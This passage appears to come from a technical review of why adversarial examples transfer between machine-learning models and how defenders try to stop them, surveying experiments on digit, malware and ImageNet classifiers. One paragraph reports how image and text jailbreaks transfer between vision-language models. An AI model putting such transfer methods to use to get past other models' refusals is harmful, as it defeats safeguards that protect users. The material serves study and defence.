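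Within each learning method, the strongly regularised target was harder to fool when the attacker had full access to it. Attackers also need larger perturbations to fool a strongly regularised surrogate, so examples that barely cross its decision boundary are more visible.

The results were similar for Android malware. Demontis and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate apps and 5,000 malicious ones, and kept 5,000 yes-or-no features. They trained the models on 30,000 apps and let the attacker add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious ones. The strongly regularised support vector machines were again the better surrogates, with p-values below 0.01 for both kernels. Random forests, which had been easy to fool on digits, were much more robust on malware. Adding a few features to an app leaves many trees unaffected, whereas the ℓ₂ attack on digits changes almost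 every pixel and so usually affects every tree.

### Did gradient alignment predict success?

Under the linear approximation, gradient alignment is the fraction of a white-box attack's effect that a transferred attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues tested this by measuring the average alignment between each surrogate and target on unaltered images. They divided the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a white-box attack, with both attacks at an ℓ₂ distance of 1. Pairs with higher alignment had higher ratios, and the correlation was statistically significant. The perturbations crafted on the surrogate and on the target were also more similar in these pairs.

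The conditions favoured this prediction. A linear machine's gradient has the same direction everywhere, so its alignment with another linear machine doesn't change during the attack. The Gaussian machines used γ = 0.01, which makes the kernel steepest at a distance of about 7 from a support vector, so a perturbation of length 1 changes the gradient only gradually. With γ = 0.5, as in Han and Rubinstein's transfer tests, the kernel is steepest at a distance of 1, and alignment at the original image would probably be a worse guide. Demontis and colleagues also started some attacks on nonlinear models from a second point, the closest permitted version of a random image from the other class, to help the attacks avoid getting stuck.

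Alignment is of limited use to a black-box attacker, who can't compute the target's gradient. The attacker can, however, choose a strongly regularised surrogate, since these tend to have better alignment.

### Attacks between support vector machines and neural networks

Charles and colleagues tested transfer between support vector machines and neural networks on a larger scale in 2018. They trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. For every ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.40, they used a 40-step gradient attack to craft 1,000 images on each model. They measured each model's average accuracy on the 50,000 images crafted on support vector machines, the 50,000 crafted on neural networks, and 50,000 with random noise of the same size. Only 2% of the images crafted on a model's own type were crafted on that model, so white-box attacks had little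 effect on the averages.

Attacks transferred well within each type of model. Support vector machines were most vulnerable to attacks crafted on other support vector machines, but attacks crafted on neural networks also worked much better than noise against them. Attacks crafted on support vector machines worked only slightly better than noise against neural networks.

Charles and colleagues connect this asymmetry to their results on classifiers with one convex region. In that setting, the max-margin direction can fail on a network even though another direction works on both kinds of model. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network has a convex region.

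A simpler explanation is that the neural networks were harder to fool. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, because the angle between two gradients doesn't depend on which model is the surrogate. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.3, and the image is 1 away from the support vector machine's boundary but 3 away from the network's. Under the linear approximation, an attack computed on the network needs a step of 3.3 to fool the support vector machine, while an attack computed on the support vector machine needs a step of 10 to fool the network. This argument is exact only for ℓ₂ attacks on linear models, so it can explain only part of the result for multi-step ℓ∞ attacks.

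Other experiments also suggest that an attack's success depends partly on the target. In Papernot and colleagues' comparison of methods, the neural network misclassified at most 38.27% of the adversarial images, whichever model was used to craft them. Demontis and colleagues found that nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, even to attackers with full access to the model.

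The type of network also seems to affect transfer. Charles and colleagues and Papernot and colleagues both used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Demontis and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, and their strongly regularised linear surrogates did well on average across a set of targets that included these networks. When Tramèr and colleagues shifted digits along the difference between class averages, the convolutional network resisted the attack much better than the fully connected one. The weak transfer from support vector machines to networks in Charles and colleagues' experiment may therefore not extend to simpler networks.

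### Which theoretical conditions do these experiments test?

Gradient alignment has the most direct support of the conditions for transfer, because Demontis and colleagues measured both the alignment and the success of the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues measured inter-boundary distances, which are how far past the surrogate's boundary an attack has to go to cross the target's. These distances are also relevant, but they combine the effects of alignment and of how far the target's boundary is from the image.

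The max-margin theorem is harder to test this way. It sets no limit on the distance, so the transfer rate within a fixed distance can neither contradict nor confirm it. The attacks also followed the surrogate's own gradient instead of the max-margin direction for the combined data. Charles and colleagues say their results support the version of the theorem that covers independent training sets, but that version may guarantee nothing for 10,000 images spread over ten digits. Attacks still transferred between their support vector machines, so transfer in practice goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

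A better test would compute the max-margin direction for each pair of digits and record how far each machine's images have to move along it. It could also test the prediction that attacks transfer between two linear machines if both have more than 71% of the largest possible margin on the combined data. That prediction applies only if a hyperplane can separate the data, which may not be possible with noisy digit images.

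The condition for machines with the same kernel gives no useful guarantee for these experiments either. Han and Rubinstein's Gaussian machines had C = 10 and 10,000 training images, which corresponds to λ = 0.000005. Leaving aside the offset, the bound on the distance D between two such machines' weight vectors is 15,000, which is uninformative because the vectors can't be more than 894 apart. Yet about two-thirds of the attacks transferred. D itself may be far smaller. Anyone with both machines could calculate it from their support vectors, then count how many of the successful attacks scored high enough on the surrogate for the condition to guarantee transfer.

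## Does shared structure explain transfer between deep networks?

Attacks transfer between two linear support vector machines when their weight vectors point in similar directions. A deep network has no single weight vector, so researchers have looked for other things that two networks might share, such as an approximately linear function, a set of patterns in the training data, or an arrangement of internal features.

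### Do networks resemble the same linear classifier?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Linear classifiers trained on different samples end up with similar weights. If networks behave like them, a perturbed input that fools one network should fool the others, and the networks should often assign it the same wrong label.

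To test this, they crafted adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. One was softmax regression, a linear model that extends logistic regression to multiple classes, and the other was an RBF network, whose scores depend on the distance to learned centres. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The reported percentages also imply that about 65% of the images that fooled the deep network fooled softmax regression, while about 30% fooled the RBF network.

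Two models that picked wrong digits at random would agree only 11% of the time. But models may make some mistakes more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to one of their deep networks, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s. Models biased towards the same digit would often agree even if their weights were quite different, so the 84.6% agreement rate may overstate how alike the models are. The team concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all.

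The proposal did worse on larger images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Untargeted attacks transferred easily between the networks, even though their input gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) cites this as evidence that alignment with a model's weight vector does not explain transfer on ImageNet.

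Almost perpendicular gradients do not entirely rule out the linear account, though. An ImageNet input typically has about 150,000 numbers, so two random directions have a cosine of around 0.0026. A cosine of 0.02 would look like zero in most tables but would be about eight times the typical chance value. An attack along the source model's gradient would then need a step 50 times the distance to the target's boundary, which is possible only because ordinary networks are so easy to fool. Still, networks with gradients this different are not close copies of one linear classifier.

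Liu and colleagues also found that targeted attacks almost never transferred with the intended label, but newer attacks often do. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon attacked the network Xception using a surrogate with a different design, ResNet50. Xception gave 10.4% of the images the intended label when the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, and 45.9% when it used a loss that directly raises the intended class's score. Because the surrogate and the target were the same in both cases, much of the earlier failure was due to the attack.

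### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that different networks learn some of the same features from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if that number is correlated with the correct label. A robust feature stays useful when an attacker makes small changes to the input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but a small change can reverse what it indicates. On this view, faint textures might help to tell cats from dogs, and training any network for accuracy would encourage it to use them.

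Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random and craft a small perturbation that makes the network choose it.
3. Relabel the altered image with that class. A slightly altered dog might now have the label "cat", so to a person the labels look random.
4. Train a new network on only these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

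On CIFAR-10, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training.

A second version made the visible content misleading. Every image got the next class in a fixed order instead of a random one, so all altered dog images, for example, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also help classify ordinary images.

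A perturbation crafted on one network may transfer because it contains patterns that genuinely indicate "cat", and a second network that has learned the same patterns will respond to them too. Ilyas and colleagues also found that transferred attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned best from the relabelled images. However, they compared only a few architectures, and some may have done well on the relabelled images simply because they learn well in general.

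In a reply published the same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others. The attack pushes that network towards a wrong label while keeping a group of separately trained networks on the correct one. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Nakkiran also constructed a data set with no useful non-robust features, and a network trained on a noisy sample of it was still easy to fool.

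The two sets of results are compatible because some perturbations exploit patterns that many networks learn, while others exploit quirks of one network. Ordinary attacks don't try to avoid the shared patterns, so they often transfer. But Nakkiran's construction shows that the similarity between two networks doesn't by itself determine whether an adversarial example transfers, because the same image can have one that transfers between them and another that doesn't.

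### Networks that agree on every input but differ inside

Two networks might learn the same patterns but store them differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* uses this possibility to distinguish attacks on a network's input from attacks on its internal values.

The argument starts with a model f(x) = w·φ(x), which could be a kernel machine or a network whose last layer is linear. A second model uses a transformed feature map and compensates for it in the weights:

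φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Here Q is any invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so the models give the same score to every input, and every input attack therefore transfers.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to each model's internal values. The first model's score changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn changes the weights (1, 0) into (0, −1). Lowering the first internal value by 1 then lowers the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

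If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the effect on the second model is a fraction R of the effect on the first, where R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction averages zero and is negative half the time. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that is 3.5%, and the chance that |R| exceeds 0.2 is below 1 in 13,000. The typical size falls as 1/√H, and only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with H. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes the size itself as falling exponentially, which contradicts its own formula.

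Such a rotation would not affect a support vector machine, because it leaves the kernel φ(x)·φ(z) unchanged. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore look unrelated if we compare their internal values one by one.

The paper's test on image classifiers used ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify them all as another chosen class. They crafted it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and applied it either to the pixels or to the values inside a particular layer. Only the pixel perturbations transferred well, though some applied inside the first layer partly worked. Using more surrogate networks to craft the perturbation did not help.

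The pixel budgets were unusually large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with the largest budget can replace the whole image, and a perturbation that adds the outline of another object would fool any competent network. Comparing attacks on pixels with attacks on internal values is still informative, but the success of the pixel attacks doesn't show that subtle perturbations transfer equally well.

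The same paper applies the distinction to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Earlier studies had found that image "jailbreaks", inputs that make a model produce content it is supposed to refuse, did not transfer between these models. In many of them, an adapter inserts the processed image into a language model, so the paper treats an image as a change to the language model's internal values. Text jailbreaks crafted on two such models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% across 14 others. Image jailbreaks did transfer when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. However, an image is an ordinary input to an image classifier, so one has to decide which role an image plays before using the distinction to predict transfer.

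The proof is correct but assumes that the two models agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Two networks that are both 95% accurate agree on most natural images, but that is little evidence that they agree on perturbed ones. The proof therefore doesn't explain why separately trained networks would respond alike to unnatural changes.

### How overlapping features create attacks

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions for different features can't all be perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this overlap.

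A small linear network shows the mechanism. The input has three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which measure the evidence for three classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network squeezes them into two dimensions by giving each class a direction:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

The internal vector is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and the score for each class is the inner product of h with that class's direction. For the input (0.7, 0.5, 0), class 1 scores 0.7 and class 2 scores 0.5, so the network correctly outputs class 1.

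To change the answer from class 1 to class 2, the attacker needs to increase class 2's score minus class 1's, which equals −x₁ + x₂ + 1.4x₃. The best ℓ₂ attack therefore moves the input along (−1, 1, 1.4). The biggest change is to the evidence for class 3, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. A step just over 0.1 long changes the input to about (0.65, 0.55, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now chooses class 2.

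Suppose a second network has v₃ = (0.6, −0.8) and is otherwise the same. It also labels the original input correctly. But in this network, extra evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 relative to that of class 2, which almost cancels the rest of the attack. The gap between the two scores shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.198.

Stevinson and colleagues prove the general version of both results. For a linear network with encoder matrix W, the best attack from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. Rotating all the internal directions together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two networks related by a rotation have the same best attacks. The two networks also compute the same function, so this is a special case of the argument about identical models. An attack on one network's internal values,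 however, would usually fail on the other.

The researchers tested whether similar arrangements lead to transfer by varying how often the evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. They trained networks from different random starting points and compared 45 pairs under each condition.

| Training inputs | Feature arrangements across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
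| Evidence for each class appears independently | Vary widely | 5% |
| Classes appear in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring tend to appear together | Nearly identical | 98% |

The team changed the data rather than the arrangement itself, so other effects of the data could in principle contribute to transfer. In a linear network, though, the attack follows algebraically from the arrangement. The experiment shows that correlations in the data can push separate training runs towards the same arrangement, which can't be derived from the algebra alone.

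When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This result holds only for the artificial task, where overlap between directions is the only weakness an attacker can use.

The researchers also trained vision transformers, another kind of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, they compared each attack's effect on the scores of bystander classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. Very strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, in a network without a narrow layer.

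Networks trained from different seeds also had similar patterns of overlap, with "cat" nearer to "dog", for example, which supports the idea that data shape the arrangement. But the pattern was quite consistent even with ten dimensions, where it predicted little about the attacks. Overlap in the last layer therefore probably explains only a small part of why attacks transfer between ordinary, accurate classifiers.

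### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer better

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses, so it offers another way to test these explanations. In an early comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) found that attacks crafted on an adversarially trained digit classifier caused 40.9% error on an ordinary one, while attacks in the other direction caused 19.6%. However, the ordinary classifier was much easier to fool, so the difference does not show that the adversarially trained one was a better surrogate.

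Springer and colleagues made the comparison properly by keeping the targets fixed. They crafted targeted attacks on ResNet50 surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training and measured how often ordinary targets predicted the intended label. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The training budgets, measured in ℓ₂ distance, were much smaller than the attacks could reach, because changing every pixel value in an ImageNet image by 16/255 gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 24.

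| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with text) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The success rates fell again with larger training budgets. Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to feature overlap. They argue that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, much more than ordinary networks' features overlap with one another. A very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so attacks crafted against it do not change those features.

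They tested this by altering one image until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to a different image. They then measured how similarly the target responded to the two images. For Xception, the average cosine similarity between its responses was 0.46 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.59 with a training budget of 0.1 and 0.40 with a budget of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21, then fell to 0.09. The similarity peaked at about the same training budgets as attack success.

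However, the cosines don't predict which targets are vulnerable. With an ordinary surrogate, CLIP's cosine of 0.53 was higher than Xception's, but CLIP gave the intended label only 0.4% of the time. The reason may be that some networks give similar responses to most images. The cosine is more useful for comparing surrogates against a single target.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the same rise and fall to the trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment described earlier. Near a training image where the loss is at a minimum, a perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by at most about σε²/2, where σ is the strongest curvature of the loss. Adversarial training penalises this increase and so makes the surrogate smoother. It also trains the surrogate on unusual images that the target has never seen, and they suspect this makes the two networks' gradients less aligned.

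To separate the effects of smoothness and gradient alignment, the researchers trained surrogates in other ways. Label smoothing, which replaces full certainty in a label such as "cat" with slightly less certainty, made surrogates smoother but reduced gradient alignment. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate against a VGG16 target from 42.3% to 28.6%. Blending pairs of training images and their labels also reduced alignment, and the success rate fell to 26.7% with mild blending and 15.5% with heavy blending. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough to make attacks transfer well.

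In another comparison, penalising large input gradients produced smoother surrogates, while sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, produced better-aligned ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation did better against VGG16 on CIFAR-10, at 64.3% to 55.6%, but the gradient penalty did better on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so neither smoothness nor alignment always matters more.

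Springer and colleagues found that slight robustness makes the surrogate's features overlap more with the target's, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it makes the two models' gradients at the original images less alike. These findings seem to conflict, but both may be right, because Springer and colleagues measured the result of a 300-step attack and Zhang and colleagues measured only the direction in which an attack starts. The gradient changes less from step to step on a smoother surrogate, so the attack might start in a slightly worse direction and still produce a perturbation that works better against the target.

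Awad and colleagues tested robust surrogates on a wider range of designs in December 2025. They used four small networks as surrogates, each with and without adversarial training, and larger networks as targets. The adversarial training used a budget of 2/255, so the robust surrogates were also only slightly robust. The eight ordinary targets averaged 78% accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered this to 32.9%, and attacks from robust ones to 26.6%. Robust surrogates had a much larger advantage when the targets had adversarial training too.

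For three pairs of closely related networks, however, the ordinary surrogate did better than the robust one against an ordinary target. Attacks from one DenseNet reduced a larger DenseNet's accuracy to 8.5% if the surrogate was ordinary and 12.0% if it was robust. The figures were 14.4% and 22.9% for two EfficientNets, and 33.9% and 39.5% for two vision transformers. For the MobileNets, the robust surrogate did better, leaving the target with 11.1% accuracy, compared with 21.3% for the ordinary one. Some related networks may share fragile features that adversarial training removes from the surrogate. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore sometimes do better with an ordinary surrogate, but one who doesn't know it is probably better off with a slightly robust one.

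Awad and colleagues attribute the general advantage to robust networks focusing on meaningful parts of an image. In their example, a robust network focused on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one focused on feather texture and background. This fits the feature-overlap explanation, but a few illustrations can't show that focusing on meaningful parts caused the higher transfer rates.

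### Does similarity cause transfer or only accompany it?

If similarity causes transfer, a direct measure of two networks' similarity should predict it. Klause and Bunzel tested this with 20 pretrained image networks and 14 attacks. They measured similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which records how similarly a layer responds to each pair of test images, then compares this pattern with another network's. Rotating a layer's internal values doesn't change the score, so CKA can detect that two networks are similar even when they store the same information differently.

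No attack's transfer rate correlated consistently with similarity across the networks. SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair, but some attacks transferred between them at some of the lowest rates in the study. Large networks were generally easier targets, and small ones were generally better surrogates. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

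Klause and Bunzel also report that a decision tree could predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the actual rate. The tree reached that accuracy only for targeted versions of two groups of attacks. For all untargeted attacks together, it was within one point 3.6% of the time and did worse than always guessing the average. The tree was also given the number of layers in each network, and the same networks appeared in both training and test pairs, so it could have used the layer counts to recognise individual networks instead of learning anything about similarity.

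The study is weak evidence for or against this explanation. The similarity scores varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57. Most of the attacks transferred about 90% of the time or more, although their average success rate on the networks they were crafted on was only 87%. Several were minimum-distance attacks, which normally transfer poorly, so the way the study counted successes may have inflated the rates. CKA also compares responses to whole images, not to small changes in them. Two models can therefore look almost identical by this measure even if their gradients are nearly perpendicular, like the pair in the earlier sine-wave example.

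The September 2026 study by Mamede and colleagues gives stronger evidence about causes because the researchers chose what the networks had in common. Their 60 deepfake detectors cover every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general images or face recognition) and five sets of training data. The researchers could therefore compare pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that did not, while holding the other properties fixed.

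The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, and the margin attack aims beyond the surrogate's boundary.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

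All eight effects were statistically significant and large compared with the average success rates of 7.2% and 19.5%. Matching the design mattered most for AutoAttack, while matching the pretraining and data mattered most for the margin attack. A ranking of surrogates based on one attack may therefore be wrong for another.

Each combination had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could affect individual pairs, but they are unlikely to explain averages over so many pairs. A bigger limitation is that Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations. Networks that share both a design and their pretraining presumably start from the same weights, and some of the benefit may come from what remains of those weights. When the designs differ, shared pretraining may instead teach the networks the same fragile patterns, which would fit Ilyas and colleagues'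 account.

The experiments are good evidence that shared training conditions cause transfer, because the transfer rate changed when researchers changed the data, the pretraining or the design. The evidence that similar internal representations cause transfer is much weaker. They can accompany transfer, but attacks on inputs don't require two networks to store information in the same way, and networks that respond alike to ordinary images may respond differently to perturbed ones.

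Transfer depends most directly on whether both networks respond alike to the particular perturbation that the attack finds. Gradient alignment measures this for a small step, but that is almost the same as measuring transfer, so the alignment itself needs an explanation. Common patterns in the data are the best-supported explanation so far, though Nakkiran's examples and the XOR data set show that they don't make transfer inevitable. A more decisive experiment would change the alignment between two networks during training while keeping their data, design, accuracy and smoothness the same, then measure whether transfer changed.

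## Can a defender stop attacks from transferring?

A defender can't choose the attacker's surrogate, but transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient, how well that gradient aligns with the surrogate's, and the position of the target's decision boundary. Researchers have tried to change all three.

### Regularising the target

Under the linear approximation, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by εSR, where S is the size of the target's gradient and R is the gradient alignment. Reducing S makes this increase smaller but may not prevent any misclassifications. For example, multiplying a linear machine's weights and offset by 0.1 cuts S to a tenth without changing any labels, with or without an attack. Regularisation helps only if it moves the boundary further from the inputs.

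Choosing a low C for a support vector machine usually does this. But it also turns the weight vector towards the difference between the class averages, which improves alignment with surrogates.

These two effects can cancel. Suppose the surrogate and the target share only the direction of the difference between the class averages, and the rest of their weight vectors are perpendicular. Let cₛ and cₜ be their cosines with the shared direction, and let h be half the distance between the averages. Giving both classes equal weight and counting mistakes as negative distances, the average distance to the target's boundary is h·cₜ. The cosine between the two models is cₛcₜ, so the average step that a transferred attack needs is

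h·cₜ / (cₛcₜ) = h/cₛ

The average step a transferred attack needs doesn't depend on the target. An attacker with full access needs an average step of h·cₜ, so raising cₜ from 0.6 to 0.95 makes that step 58% longer but doesn't change the transferred one. The effect of cₜ won't cancel exactly in real machines, but regularising a linear target may do much less against transferred attacks than against white-box ones.

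Lowering C can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 on the first feature and by 2 on the second, and each feature has independent normal noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 respectively. A machine that uses only the first feature almost never errs, but the average input is 0.5 from its boundary. A very low C points the weight vector along the difference between the averages, which raises the average distance to 1.12 but also raises the error rate to about 27%.

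For neural networks, Zimmer and Karame found that *less* regularisation made networks more robust to transfer attacks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decay, momentum and batch sizes. A low learning rate regularises a network less, because training tends to settle on sharper solutions. They then attacked each network with a transfer attack crafted on ten surrogates and with the Square attack, which searches for a perturbation by querying the target up to 500 times. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a single network.

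| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Defending against transfer attacks conflicts with defending against query attacks because the two use different information. A transfer attack follows the gradients of the surrogates, which are usually fairly smooth, so it tends to miss a target with a more irregular loss. A query attack only has to find a place where the target's boundary comes close to the image, whether or not the target resembles a surrogate, and an irregular loss makes such places more common.

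Tuning all four settings together gave a better compromise. A single network reached 51% accuracy under the transfer attack, 30% under the query attack and 87% on unaltered images. An ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate and unevenly mixed part of the data, reached 51% under transfer, 47% under queries and 90% on unaltered images. Adversarial training took more computing time, but for a single network it still beat tuning by 18 percentage points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack, with 1 point less accuracy on unaltered images.

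All ten surrogates used default training settings. An attacker who guessed that the target had a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way, and some of the 48% might then disappear.

### Ensembles with different gradients

A defender can try to lower alignment by combining several networks that respond to different perturbations. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for every pair of networks in an ensemble:

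λₐ·|R| + λ_b·max(‖∇ℓ‖₂ + ‖∇ℓ′‖₂)

Here R is the alignment between the pair's gradients at a training image, the maximum is over a small region around that image, and λₐ and λ_b set the strength of the two parts. The first part pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. It uses the absolute value of R because a penalty on R itself would favour opposite gradients, and the researchers expected networks with such gradients to contradict each other. The second part keeps the gradients small across the region, which makes the networks smoother.

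Even perpendicular gradients offer limited protection. If the n networks in an ensemble have perpendicular gradients of equal length, an attacker who has all the networks can move along the sum of the gradients, which has a cosine of 1/√n with each. Under the linear approximation, the step that fools every network is only √n times as long as the step that fools one, or 1.7 times for three networks. The gradient of a surrogate from outside the ensemble can't have a cosine above 1/√n with every network's gradient at once, and its cosines may be much lower.

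The experiments show why smoothness also matters. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full access. DVERGE, an earlier method, trains the networks to rely on different non-robust features.

| Training method | One step, budget 0.02 | 50 steps, budget 0.01 | 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on alignment only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on alignment, and on gradient size at the training images | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
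| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

With the alignment penalty alone, the ensemble resists a single step along the gradient at the original image, but fails completely when the attacker takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The penalty presumably made the gradients diverge at the training images but not in the space around them. The earlier sine-wave example has the same weakness.

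TRS does best against the multi-step attacks, but the perturbation budgets are small. At a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, the ensemble classifies only 15% of images correctly.

TRS did better against attacks transferred from other models. The researchers crafted images on ensembles of three, five and eight networks with standard training, made 18 attempts per image, and counted the defence as beaten if any attempt worked. With a perturbation budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, TRS kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble fell below 6%. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4, it kept over 85%, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE. A harder test would give the attacker a separately trained TRS ensemble, which might share more of the target's remaining weaknesses.

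### Random filters in front of one network

Training several networks takes a lot of computation. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) instead puts four small filters in front of one existing network and applies them at random. Each filter makes a small, learned change to the image. Training keeps the network's predictions accurate through every filter, penalises the squared cosine between the gradients through different filters, and includes adversarial images crafted on the network without filters.

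The paper supports the method with a bound on the probability that an attack crafted through one filter works through another. The bound is proportional to the squared cosine between the two gradients, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. This can't be right in general, because curvature can still raise the target's loss. The proof sketch also squares the cosine without justification. Under the linear approximation, the effect is proportional to the cosine itself, so a cosine of 0.1 leaves a tenth of the white-box effect rather than the hundredth that squaring implies.

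The evidence for the method comes from experiments on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With a ResNet as the base network, accuracy was 84.7% on unaltered images. An attacker who crafted images on the base network, without knowing about the filters, reduced it to 76.2%. Without the penalties on gradient similarity, accuracy under this attack was 75.7%, so the diverging gradients made almost no difference to this kind of transfer. Training on attacks against the base network probably accounts for most of the protection.

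The penalties mattered when the attacker adapted to the defence. Guesmi and Shafique averaged the gradient over the random filters, which is the standard way to attack a randomised defence. Accuracy under this attack was 3.7% without the penalties and 53.8% with them. Across four base networks and two adaptive attacks, the full method kept accuracy at 48–57%. A variant of the attack that also replaced the filters' gradients with an approximation left accuracy higher, at 51–64%. That approximation is meant for filters whose gradients an attacker can't compute, but these filters have ordinary gradients, so 48–57% is the relevant range.

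Even the lower figures are surprisingly good. Four perpendicular gradients should make the attacker's step only about twice as long, so a budget of 4/255 against the filters should work roughly like 2/255 against a network without them. Ordinary ImageNet networks rarely withstand an attack of that size. Either the penalties did something more useful than separating the gradients, or the attacks were not strong enough. The researchers checked that the computed gradients matched the measured changes in loss, which makes the simplest kind of attack failure less likely. Many of the published percentages are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images and a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

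### Adversarial training and shared weak spots

Adversarial training tries to move the target's boundary away from the inputs, but early versions barely did so. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that it widened the gap between the surrogate's boundary and the target's only from 0.32 to 0.63, far too little to stop an attack that can move an input by up to 5. They argue that such defences mainly damage the gradient information that a white-box attacker relies on. An attacker can still use the intact gradients of an undefended surrogate to reach the target's boundary.

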